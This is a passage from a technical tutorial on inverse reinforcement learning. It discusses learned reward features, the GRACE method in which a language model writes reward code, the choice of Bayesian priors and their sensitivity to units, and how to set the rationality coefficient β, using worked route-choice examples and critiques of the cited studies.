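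Bobu and colleagues compared this approach with a maximum entropy network that learned the reward from the raw state. In one set of tests, the robot already knew two features, one of them irrelevant, but lacked a third. The network also received the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states each, about twice as many as a trace. In the other set, the robot started with no features, and the true reward depended on one, two or three. With three features, the network got up to 30 demonstrations, or about 1,900 states, while the taught version got up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, or about 1,100 states. They measured how far each learned reward was from the true one over 10,000 arm positions.

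| What the robot had to learn | Teacher of the features | Error compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Researchers | Lower with every amount of data (p < 0.0001) |
| One missing feature | Study participants | Lower (p < 0.0001) |
| All features | Researchers | Lower with most amounts of data (p < 0.0001) |
| All features | Study participants | No significant difference |

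With a single simple feature, the network matched teaching once it had enough demonstrations. Teaching had no reliable advantage in the last row, which is the most realistic case for a household robot. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the participants, who had only a simulator and a mouse, while the network learned from the researchers' demonstrations on the real robot. Still, errors in several features can add up when the robot combines them.

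The participants also knew which features to teach. A person at home first has to work out what is bothering them, and a feature like comfort may be hard to express by moving an arm. Even the raw state required some choices by hand. The full description of the arm and objects had 97 numbers, and the networks picked up accidental correlations among them, so the researchers cut it to 36. They then trained each feature on either positions or orientations, because using both still caused trouble. Teaching moves much of the specification from the designer to the user, who may know better what matters but has less practice at explaining it.

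### Letting a language model write the reward

Earlier language-model methods could write reward code, but they needed more than demonstrations. As Sapora and colleagues describe them, Eureka (2023) uses the true reward to judge its programs, and Code as Reward (2024) needs a description of the task or its goal states. GRACE is meant to work from demonstrations alone. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads some of the expert's trajectories, along with examples of random behaviour, and writes several reward functions in Python.
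2. An evolutionary search improves them. It picks promising programs and shows the language model their code, some states they score wrongly, and the rewards they gave. The model rewrites the code, and the search keeps the best versions.
3. An RL agent trains on the best reward. Its trajectories join the negative examples, which may expose loopholes, and the search resumes.

The search scores each program with AIRL's discriminator loss, which favors programs that give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to other states. The main settings were a population of 20 programs and 100 generations, and the search made about 2,000 calls to the language model for each simulated robot.

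Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on the robots in the table above, on the clock app of an Android phone, and on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The phone tasks had 8 to 12 human demonstrations each. With eight expert trajectories for each of the 20 BabyAI levels, the rewards perfectly separated expert states from negative ones on held-out data. An agent trained on a single reward for many levels succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for PPO on the true reward and 31% for GAIL.

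GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on every BabyAI level, although GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per level. But GAIL's reward model had to interpret images, while GRACE's programs read a grid of codes for each object's type and colour. Some of the difference may come from the input rather than from the language model. On the simulated robots, where Sapora and colleagues also claim that GRACE matches or beats the baselines on all tasks, both versions scored about 600 to 700 points below GAIL and AIRL on Humanoid. They suspect that the language model struggles with long lists of numbers. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.)

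### What GRACE knows besides the demonstrations

Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE needs no task description or domain-specific adaptation. Their prompt templates have slots for the environment's source code and a description of the state. They left this information out of the experiments, but the language model still received a good deal of other help.

The generated programs take the user's instruction as an input. In BabyAI, the code searches the instruction for words like "red" and "ball". In the clock app, the code reads the requested time from the instruction and compares it with the digits on the screen. These instructions describe the task, even if nobody wrote a separate description for GRACE. The language model has also learned what a timer is and that an hour has 3,600 seconds, which a network starting from random weights would still have to learn.

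The form of the state also helps, because the phone's screen arrives as structured text with labels such as "Timer" and "Pause", which removes the difficult task of recognising buttons. In BabyAI, only the last state of each expert trajectory counts as a positive example, because the episode ends when the agent succeeds. This points GRACE to the goal, though GAIL had the same advantage.

The researchers also adapted the procedure to each domain. They collected new trajectories from the learning agent only for the simulated robots, and let the language model discard irrelevant expert states only for the phone. When an accurate reward produced a poor agent, they asked the model to reshape the reward so that it rose steadily along the expert's trajectories. Finn and colleagues built the same assumption of steady progress into their cost. To notice that the agent is poor, someone needs a way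 to judge success other than the learned reward.

BabyAI is public, so the language model may have seen its code during training. Sapora and colleagues added three new levels to check for this. On two of them, even agents trained on the true reward almost never succeeded, so little can be learned from those results. On the third, the agent must open the door that matches the colour of a key. PPO on the true reward succeeded 79% of the time and GRACE 35%. GRACE's reward for this level had perfectly separated held-out examples of success from random behaviour, but that distinction is easy, and a reward can make it without being useful for training an agent.

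The simulated robots are a better test of the claim, because their states are lists of unnamed numbers and there is no instruction to read. GRACE did well on three of the four, so it can work without familiar words. But it isn't clear that it inferred the expert's goal. Its published reward for Hopper gives bonuses and penalties for numbered state variables according to whether those variables tend to be positive or negative for the expert.

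One advantage of code is that people can check it, and this program contains a mistake. A comment describes a strong bonus for negative values of the first variable, but the code adds min(0, x) × 2, which is negative when x is negative, and a later line subtracts a little more. A value of −1 therefore contributes −2.5 to the reward, compared with −2 for a value of +1, the opposite of what the comment describes. The robot still learned to hop, so its score did not reveal the mistake.

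Other failures resemble missing features. On a level where the agent must open two doors in a particular order, GRACE often wrote rewards that ignored the order. On another level, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping the right objects without checking where they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable negative example, such as a trajectory that opens the doors in the wrong order, easily fixes such errors. The user then has to think of what the program might be missing, much as they would when writing a feature list, but they can read the program first.

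## Choosing a prior over reward functions

Many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations, so every IRL method needs a way to choose among them. In Bayesian IRL, the user makes this choice explicitly by setting a prior. The prior affects the posterior most where the demonstrations are least informative, such as in states the expert never visited.

### From prior to posterior

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, rather than exploring, and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. The likelihood is then a product of Boltzmann probabilities, one for each observed action.

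PolicyWalk, their random walk through candidate rewards, only ever compares two rewards, so it never needs the constant that would turn prior times likelihood into a probability:

1. Pick a random point on a grid of possible reward functions, and find the optimal policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring point on the grid at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the new reward. If it isn't, improve it with a few steps of policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm.
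4. Divide the new reward's prior times likelihood by the old reward's. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new reward. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Return to step 2. After many steps, average the rewards along the walk.

Step 3 saves a lot of computing, because a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy the same or nearly so.

In the route example, suppose waiting in minutes is the only feature, β is 1, and the prior on its weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A walk on a grid with spacing 0.1 accepts a step from 0.6 to 0.7 with probability 96% and a step from 1.5 to 1.6 with probability 63%. It always accepts the reverse steps, so it spends most of its time around 0.6.

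Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the range of rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They say this isn't a real restriction because the user can scale the rewards up again afterwards. Scaling leaves the optimal policy for a given reward unchanged, but it doesn't restore the original posterior. At a fixed β, making the range N times smaller has the same effect on the likelihood as dividing β by N, so when N is large the learner would treat the expert as almost random.

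The user also has to decide how to summarise the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir favour the mean because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest average value over the posterior. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), prefer the single most probable reward. Their counterexample is a five-state chain with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. The learner saw the correct action in every state, and the prior was centred on the true rewards, but the optimal policy for the posterior mean was still wrong in the leftmost state, while the most probable reward gave the right policy. The two results are compatible, since a policy can be best on average over the posterior and still be wrong for the actual expert.

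### Which prior suits which task

Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors. All except the last treat the rewards of different states as independent.

| Prior | Rewards it favours | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None, within a set range | The user knows only the range |
| Flat over all numbers | None | The user doesn't want to set a range |
| Normal | Small rewards, with very few large ones | Most states hardly matter |
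| Laplacian | Rewards near zero, with occasional large ones | Most states hardly matter |
| Beta | Rewards near the bottom or top of the range | Planning problems with a few goal states |
| Ising | Related rewards in neighbouring states | States that differ only in details |

The normal and Laplacian priors have been suggested for the same tasks, but the choice between them can matter. A normal prior with standard deviation 1 subtracts r²/2 from the log-probability for each reward r, so one reward of 3 lowers it by 4.5, while three rewards of 1 lower it by 1.5 in total. A Laplacian prior subtracts an amount proportional to |r|, so it subtracts the same amount in both cases. The normal prior therefore tends to spread an effect over several features, while the Laplacian can put it all on one.

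In the earlier example with overlapping features, all traffic moves at 30 km/h, so the data determine only w_km + 2w_min = 0.549, where w_min is the weight on driving time. A weak normal prior splits this into 0.110 per kilometre and 0.220 per minute, while a weak Laplacian prior puts all the weight on time, at 0.275 per minute. A driver choosing between 6 km of city streets and 12 km of fast motorway takes the motorway on 66% of trips under the normal prior's weights and 84% under the Laplacian's.

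"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir) describes its Beta prior as suited to problems where most states have low rewards and a few have high ones, but the formula is symmetric. It puts about a fifth of the states in the top tenth of the reward range and another fifth in the bottom tenth. A user who expects only a few goals needs a version skewed toward low rewards.

The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, has the form

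P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, and that detail often has no effect on the reward. The user sets J, which controls how neighbouring rewards are related, and H, which shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards.

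"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports that an Ising prior recovered the rewards of games significantly better than uniform and normal priors did. The games were generated for the experiment, so the test shows that a suitable prior helps, but not how easily someone could find one for a real task. A second experiment used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated experts, one that had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL with a uniform prior came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's method, and its policies lost less value. It did so even though its prior was somewhat wrong, since the true rewards came from a normal distribution.

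A prior can also encode partial knowledge of a task. Choi and Kim simulated a race-car driver and assumed they knew that the driver wanted to reach the goal, but not what speed the driver preferred. They gave the goal weight a normal prior with mean 1 and the other four weights normal priors with mean 0, all with standard deviation 1. For a fast driver, whose true weights were 1 for the goal and 0.1 for high speed, the most probable weights were 1.00 and 0.29. The driver took 20.4 steps on average to reach the goal. The policy from the most probable weights took 24.8 steps because it spent longer driving fast on the track, and the policy from the posterior mean took 33.0.

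### Penalties as priors

Users of non-Bayesian methods choose a prior too, often without calling it one. The logarithm of the posterior is

log P(R | demonstrations) = log P(demonstrations | R) + log P(R) + constant

A method that maximises a measure of fit minus a penalty finds the most probable reward under a prior whose logarithm is the negative of the penalty. A penalty of λΣw² corresponds to a normal prior with standard deviation 1/√(2λ), so λ = ½ gives a standard deviation of 1. A penalty of λΣ|w| corresponds to a Laplacian prior, and a hard limit on each weight corresponds to a uniform prior. Weight decay in a neural network corresponds to a normal prior on the network's weights.

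Ramachandran and Amir state, without giving the proof, that Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the policy is optimal. Choi and Kim extended the idea to other methods by replacing the Boltzmann likelihood with exp(βf), where f is the method's measure of fit. In their scheme, a simplified form of maximum margin planning has a normal prior, and maximum entropy IRL, Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching, and Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories have uniform priors.

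A uniform prior on the weights can still imply strong expectations about behaviour. Suppose the weight on a minute of waiting is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. The driver takes each route on at least one day in ten only if the weight is between −1.1 and 1.1, which has a prior probability of 11%. The other 89% of the prior describes drivers who rarely vary their route.

### From minutes to hours

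The same normal prior can be harmless in one unit and ruinous in another. Suppose again that waiting is the only feature and β = 1. Let x be the extra waiting on route B, so that

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−xw))

With eight days on route A, two on route B, and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the log-posterior is, up to a constant,

8 ln P(A) + 2 ln(1 − P(A)) − w²/2

The derivative of P(A) with respect to w is xP(A)(1 − P(A)). Setting the derivative of the log-posterior to zero therefore gives

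w = x(8 − 10P(A))

Without the prior, the left side would be zero and P(A) would be exactly 80%. In minutes, x = 2 and the condition is w = 16 − 20P(A). At w = 0.60, P(A) is 0.769 and the right side is 0.63, which is slightly too high. At w = 0.61, the right side is 0.56, which is too low. The solution is w = 0.604, with a predicted share of 77% for route A. The prior lowers the weight a little from 0.693, the value that fits the data exactly.

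With time measured in hours, x = 1/30 and the condition is w = (8 − 10P(A))/30. If w is positive, P(A) is at least one half, so w can be at most 3/30 = 0.1. The solution is w = 0.0997, which makes xw about 0.0033 and P(A) = 50.1%, so the learner predicts that the driver is practically indifferent between the routes. The weight that fits the data is 60 × 0.693 = 41.6 per hour, more than 41 standard deviations from the prior mean.

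More data would correct this only slowly. After 1,000 days in the same proportions, the prediction is 80.0% when time is measured in minutes but only 56% when it is measured in hours. With a uniform prior from −10 to 10, no amount of data would correct the prediction in hours, because the prior excludes every share of route A above 58% in that unit.

Converting the prior together with the feature fixes the problem. A standard deviation of 1 per minute becomes 60 per hour, and the prediction is 77% again. Many users instead divide each feature by its standard deviation in the data, which removes the dependence on units. This assumes that a typical variation in one feature matters about as much as a typical variation in any other.

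Units also determine which of two overlapping features gets the weight. In the motorway example, the Laplacian prior put all the weight on driving time in minutes. If the user records time in hours, its weight must be 60 times larger to have the same effect, so the prior puts all the weight on distance instead. The predicted share of motorway trips falls from 84% to 4%.

### Learning the prior from other experts

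A user with records from several drivers can estimate the prior instead of setting it by hand. In a hierarchical prior, each driver's weight comes from a shared distribution whose mean and spread are also unknown, and the learner infers the weights, mean and spread together.

Suppose records of many other drivers show that their weights on a minute of waiting average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Using this as the prior for the driver with ten recorded days gives a weight of 0.54 and a predicted share of 75% for route A. If waiting were measured in hours, the mean would be 30 and the standard deviation 12, but the prediction would be the same, because the prior's scale now comes from the other drivers' data instead of the user's guess.

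The user still needs a prior for the shared mean and spread, though it matters little when there are many drivers. With only three or four, the data provide little information about the spread, so its prior largely determines how strongly the learner pulls each driver's estimated reward towards the group average. The user also has to decide who belongs in the group, because a prior learned from commuters would be misleading for an ambulance driver.

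*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) uses a structured prior for a single agent, with one prior on the reward and another on the policy given the reward. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the policy prior reduces to a prior on β, for which the paper uses a gamma distribution. The user then chooses the two parameters of the gamma distribution instead of a fixed β. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also extended Bayesian IRL to several experts in 2011.

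A prior can come from other tasks as well as from other people. Kelvin Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019 to learn a prior from demonstrations of related tasks, so that a new task needs fewer demonstrations. A robot that has learned to put away plates and bowls might start a new task with a prior that favors reward functions that penalize breakage. This works only if someone has collected the earlier demonstrations and correctly judged that the tasks are related.

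### When the number of types is unknown

Pooled demonstrations often come from people with different preferences, and the user may not know who wrote which record or how many kinds of people there are. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, handle this with a Dirichlet process prior, building on earlier work by Choi and Kim. Each trajectory belongs to a cluster, and all trajectories in a cluster share the same reward weights. The sampler repeats two steps:

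1. Reassign each trajectory. It joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of other trajectories there times its likelihood under that cluster's weights. It starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a number α times its likelihood under newly drawn weights.
2. Propose a small random change to each cluster's weights, and accept or reject it much as PolicyWalk does.

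The user no longer sets the number of types, but does set α, β and the distribution of new weights. Katupilla and Lakshminath set both α and β to 5 and draw each new weight from a standard normal distribution. With α = 5 and 20 trajectories, the expected number of clusters under the prior is about 8.5.

The main test had 20 trajectories from two types of simulated expert, one that liked red objects and one that liked blue. After 500 rounds, the sampler had sorted every trajectory correctly. With three types of expert, it found the right number of clusters but assigned many trajectories to the wrong cluster.

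The sampler separated the experts well but learned little about the direction of their preferences. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the average distance between the true and recovered vectors was 1.355, close to the 1.414 between perpendicular vectors. Part of the reason may be that the default grid contained no blue objects, so the demonstrations held no information about the weight on blue, and only the prior could determine it.

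Katupilla and Lakshminath also varied α, using 300 rounds and one random seed. Values of 1, 3 and 5 gave three clusters, and 7 and 10 gave four, although the true number was two. The main run with α = 5 reached two clusters, so the extra clusters here may be due as much to the sampler not having converged as to α.

Katupilla and Lakshminath's new contribution is to divide the trajectories among several processors. Eight processors made the sampler 4.79 times faster, but the clustering score fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The processors update the weights separately, and the program then treats two copies of a cluster as different if their weights differ by more than a millionth. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest updating all the weights in one place, which should fix this. Their parallel method reduces computing time but does not change the choice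 of prior.

### Averaging over every compatible reward

A user with no other experts and no opinion about the reward might want a prior that treats all behaviour equally. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that a uniform prior on rewards doesn't do this.

Suppose a driver can take a main road straight to work, or a side road to a river with two bridges. The rewards of both roads and both bridges are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, with γ = 0.9. The side road is optimal in 62% of draws, because it lets the driver choose the better bridge. A prior that gave equal weight to all four policies (either road, combined with either bridge) would make this 50%.

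Lazzati and Metelli propose a uniform prior over a different set of rewards. They limit how large the optimal values and advantages can be, instead of limiting the rewards themselves. In the environment where the expert acted, every deterministic policy then has the same prior weight, and similar results hold for noisy experts. They take the average of all the rewards in this set that are compatible with the expert's behaviour, and plan with it in the new environment. The average has a simple formula for each model of the expert:

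| Model of the expert | Average compatible reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action in each visited state, 0 for the other actions there |
| Maximum entropy | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a \| s) minus its largest value in that state |

The limits only need to be large enough, so the user doesn't have to choose a scale for the reward. The learner can estimate the average by counting the expert's actions, without planning or sampling.

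But log π only describes the behaviour. In the earlier bridge example, the driver takes the side road on 33% of days, so the average reward is −1.10 for the side road, −0.40 for the main road and 0 for crossing the bridge. Once the city extends the side road to work, a learner using these rewards still picks the main road, although the driver would now usually take the side road. The average does not reflect the driver's dislike of the bridge, because explanations in which the bridge is unpleasant cancel out those in which it is pleasant.

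Lazzati and Metelli also show, in an appendix, that the equal weighting might not hold in a new environment. Values and advantages depend on where each action leads, so a set of rewards that is balanced for one road network can be unbalanced for another. This weakens the case for the method, since its purpose is to carry behaviour over to new environments. They describe their prior as a mathematical tool for choosing between overly optimistic and overly cautious methods, and don't claim that the expert's reward comes from it.

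Their simulations show the behaviour this produces. An expert moves around a grid, and in the new environment each arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. The learner largely repeats the expert's actions rather than trying to reach the same places. This is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but wrong if the expert wanted to reach a particular place.

### Bayesian IRL without repeated planning

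PolicyWalk and similar samplers become too slow in large problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning by working with the optimal values Q\* instead of the rewards. Given these values, the reward follows in one step:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[max_{a′} Q\*(s′, a′)]

In the original bridge example, the side road has a value of −3.7 and the best value at the bridge is −3, so the side road's reward is −3.7 + 0.9 × 3 = −1.

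QVIRL trains a neural network to output a mean and standard deviation for each Q-value, along with the correlations between Q-values. It approximates the posterior with a normal distribution instead of sampling from it. The training objective favours accurate predictions of the expert's actions and penalises differences between the implied distribution of rewards and the prior.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random grids of 64 states, each with five demonstrations of at most five steps. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, compared with 88.8% for a slower sampling method and 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. This is a good result, but the prior was the same normal distribution that had generated the rewards. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so the intervals for the other states depended heavily on the prior, and a wrong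 prior could make them much less accurate.

QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from the screen image about as well as a leading imitation method. Outside the grids, its prior is a Gaussian process, and the researchers set it separately for each type of task:

| Task | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | −1 | 50 at the start, then learned | How quickly rewards vary with each feature, estimated from the demonstrations and then learned |
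| Simulated highway driving | −1 | 1 at the start, then learned | The same |
| Atari games | 0 | 0.5 | Hand-set weights for similarity of image patches, motion, layout and pixels, and hand-written descriptions of the actions |

The standard deviations were chosen to roughly match the size of each task's true rewards, which someone inferring a person's preferences would not know. In these larger tasks, the user also sets how much weight to give the penalty for departing from the prior relative to the fit to the demonstrations, whereas Bayes' rule fixes that balance in the small grids.

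### Refitting under other priors

Since a prior is partly a guess, the user should find out which results depend on it:

1. Write down several priors that informed people might defend. Vary the centre, the spread and the shape.
2. Before fitting, draw rewards from each prior and look at the behaviour they predict. Drop or repair any prior that mostly predicts absurd behaviour.
3. Refit with each prior, keeping the features and β the same.
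4. Compare the results that matter for the decision, such as the predicted response to a change, as well as the weights.
5. Report which conclusions change, and look for demonstrations that would settle them.

In the route example, suppose the user includes both distance and waiting as features and wants to predict what the driver will do when roadworks lengthen route A to 12 km. The table gives the most probable prediction under four priors, all with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight (before any truncation). The last column gives the prediction when the data also include the ten gym trips, on nine of which the driver took the road that was 4 km shorter.

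| Prior on both weights | Route A today | Route A at 12 km | Route A at 12 km, with gym trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | 78% | 87% | 54% |
| Normal, mean 0, no negative weights | 77% | 77% | 54% |
| Normal, mean 0.5 | 78% | 72% | 55% |
| Normal, mean 1 | 78% | 48% | 55% |

The user can conclude from the commute alone that the driver prefers route A today, but the predicted effect of the roadworks depends almost entirely on the prior. With the normal prior with mean 0, the user would even infer that the driver enjoys distance, because small weights of opposite sign explain the choices with the smallest penalty under that prior. The gym trips provide separate evidence about distance, and including them makes the four predictions nearly agree.

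On grids of 576 cells, Choi and Kim compared the most probable weights under a uniform prior with those under the normal prior that had generated the true weights. The table gives the distance between the learned and true weights, and the value lost by acting on the learned weights.

| Number of features | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, normal | Value lost, uniform | Value lost, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
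| 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |

With 36 features, the prior changed the weights greatly but hardly affected the learned behaviour. With 576 features and the same amount of data, the uniform prior more than doubled the loss. The low weight errors under the normal prior may be less impressive than they look. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1, but if that figure is the standard deviation, guessing zero for every weight would give errors of about 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4.

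A user who has posterior samples from one prior may be able to switch to another without running the whole method again. The likelihood does not depend on the prior, so the user can weight each sampled reward by its probability under the new prior divided by its probability under the old one. This works only if the old samples cover the rewards that the new prior favours. If a few samples end up with nearly all the weight, the user has to run the method again with the new prior.

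Predictions can agree closely across priors and still be wrong, for example if every fit leaves out waiting time or uses the same wrong β.

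## Setting the temperature of the behaviour model

The rationality coefficient β determines how strongly each observed choice counts as evidence about the reward. At a high β, the learner treats the expert's choices as nearly always right, and lowering β makes it allow for more mistakes. Many users leave β at 1, and whether this does any harm depends on what else they have fixed.

### Multiplying or dividing

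In the Boltzmann formula used so far, β multiplies value, as it does in the work of Bajgar and colleagues. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that other papers use a different letter or divide by the parameter. The name a paper gives the parameter can also be wrong. *Showing versus Doing*, a study of teaching by demonstration, calls λ an inverse temperature, but λ is the temperature, because the paper divides by it and a large λ makes the expert choose at random.

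The preprint of Arora and Doshi's survey has a related slip. Its formula divides by β, so a lower β magnifies the differences in value and makes the expert less exploratory, but the text says that a lower β makes the expert more exploratory.

Putting a large number into the formula for two actions worth 1 and 0 quickly shows whether the parameter multiplies or divides the values. With the parameter at 10, the better action has a probability of 99.995% if the formula multiplies and 52.5% if it divides. Copying a value of 10 from a paper whose formula multiplies into code that divides therefore models a nearly perfect expert as nearly random.

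Papers also differ in the values that β multiplies. Bajgar and colleagues use Q\*, the value of an action if the expert behaves optimally afterwards, while Ghosal and colleagues assume that the expert will keep acting noisily. The same β can therefore describe different behaviour in tasks with several steps.

### When β only changes the units

The choice of β is harmless when there is only one kind of data and the reward can be any size, because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a learner assuming β can't distinguish an expert whose true coefficient is β_E from one whose coefficient is β and whose reward is β_E/β times as large, provided the method allows rewards of that size. Measured against the original reward, the expert's suboptimality grows with the square of the mismatch,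 and more demonstrations don't remove it.

A limit on the reward weights can break the equivalence between changing β and rescaling the weights. Suppose waiting time is the only feature in the commuter's reward, and its weight can't exceed 1. Route B has two more minutes of waiting than route A, and the commuter takes A on 80% of days. The learner can match that rate with a weight of 0.693 at β = 1 or 0.347 at β = 2. At β = 0.5 it would need a weight of 1.386, which is over the limit. The closest it can get is a weight of 1, which predicts route A on 73% of days.

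Fixing the length of the weight vector has a larger effect. Suppose the user includes both distance and waiting, requires nonnegative weights, and sets the vector's length to 1.

| Assumed β | w_km | w_wait | A minute of waiting is as bad as | Route A today | Route A at 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.963 | 3.6 km | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.859 | 1.7 km | 80% | 34% |

Both values of β fit the commute perfectly, but they imply different trade-offs and different responses to the roadworks. The weights can no longer grow or shrink to compensate for a change in β, so their direction changes instead.

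A prior also fixes the scale, though less rigidly. Suppose the difference in reward between A and B has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the driver takes A once. The most probable difference is 0.05 at β = 0.1, 0.40 at β = 1, 0.34 at β = 10, and 0.07 at β = 100. The prior keeps the estimate near zero at very low β because the choice is weak evidence, and at very high β because a tiny difference is enough to explain the choice. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) finds the effect at high β in a three-state problem, where updates pull the reward back to the prior as the temperature approaches zero.

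Different kinds of feedback also need a common scale. Suppose the driver picks the route with two minutes less waiting on 80% of trips, when nothing else differs. In a questionnaire, the driver also prefers a free road to an identical one with a €1 toll in 16 of 17 answers. With β = 1 for both, the weights are 0.693 for a minute of waiting and 2.77 for a euro, so a euro is worth four minutes. But people may answer questions more carefully than they choose routes. If β is 2 for the questionnaire and 1 for driving, a euro is worth only two minutes, and using β = 1 for both would double the driver's apparent concern about money.

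### How much one choice should count

Suppose a learner assigns equal prior probability to two rewards. Route A scores 1 higher than route B under the first reward and 1 lower under the second. The driver takes A once. The probability of this choice is 1/(1 + e^−β) under the first reward and 1/(1 + e^β) under the second. These add up to 1, so with equal priors the posterior probability of the first reward is also 1/(1 + e^−β). The last column shows the result when the learner instead starts with a 90% prior on the second reward.

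| Assumed β | Belief in the first reward, starting from 50% | Belief in the first reward, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% |

If the driver prefers B but takes A by mistake, the choice misleads the learner most when β is high. At β = 5, one such mistake is enough to overturn a well-founded prior.

Later correct choices can offset a mistake, but a high β can still lead the learner to reject the true reward. Suppose the driver values A over B by 1, and takes A nine times and B once. The learner compares this true reward with one that values both routes equally. At β = 1, the ten choices favour the true reward by about 16 to 1. At β = 10, they favour the equal reward by about 22 to 1, because a driver that reliable would almost never take B if the true reward were right.

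### Three propositions about a wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β should do more harm than underestimating it.

The first claim is that if the person always chooses optimally, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. This is too strong. The proof considers only the chosen option's value and omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which includes the alternatives. Suppose the true reward puts A ahead of B by 1, and another candidate puts A ahead by 3. If a driver always takes A, the other candidate has the higher likelihood at every positive, finite β. However, the true reward never gives an optimal choice a lower probability than random choice would, so a perfect expert's data can't be strong evidence against it.

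According to the second proposition, the learner becomes more confident as β rises. At β = 0, the choices carry no information, so the posterior equals the prior. As β goes to infinity, the only rewards that remain are those under which the observed choices were best.

The third concerns a person who makes a mistake. If the chosen option is worse than the best one by an amount Δ under the true reward, then

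P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−βΔ)

so this limit on the true reward's likelihood falls exponentially with β. For a mistake that costs 1, the limit is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. A robot that assumes too high a β can therefore fit its reward to a person's mistakes.

### Grid worlds and seven volunteers

Ghosal and colleagues tested these ideas on 10-by-10 grids with a goal in the bottom-right corner. Each cell had one of four colours. The reward gave each colour a value, and the four values formed a vector of length 1. A simulated person gave one of three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or emergency stops, where the person decides when the robot should stop following a planned path.

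To calibrate β, the learner gave the simulated person four known rewards, asked for feedback five times on each, and chose the β that made the responses most likely. It then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The researchers compared this fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true β, and measured the reward lost by acting on the average of the posterior.

When the person's feedback was very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default of 1 and about as well as the true value. When the person was more reliable than the default implies, using the default did little harm to the resulting behaviour but made the inferred values of the colours less accurate. A low default may therefore be good enough for a robot that only has to act, but not for a researcher who wants to interpret the reward.

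Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise users who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. This advice can fail when the weights are limited, as in the earlier examples. If the rewards can't grow to compensate for an underestimate, it can distort the trade-offs, and collecting more of the same data won't help.

In the user study, seven participants received five known rewards and each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons per reward. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers ran the game at six steps per second and had the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour. The researchers then treated each reward in turn as unknown and fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four.

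| Feedback | Result of fitting β instead of using 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses which kind to request | Better, by the largest margin | 0.0001 |

This is the expected pattern, since participants made many mistakes in the demonstrations and few in the comparisons. But the 35 trials came from only seven people, and if the tests treated the trials as independent, the p-values are too low. The participants were also pursuing a reward shown on the screen, so the study doesn't establish how consistently people pursue their own goals.

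### People who err in one direction

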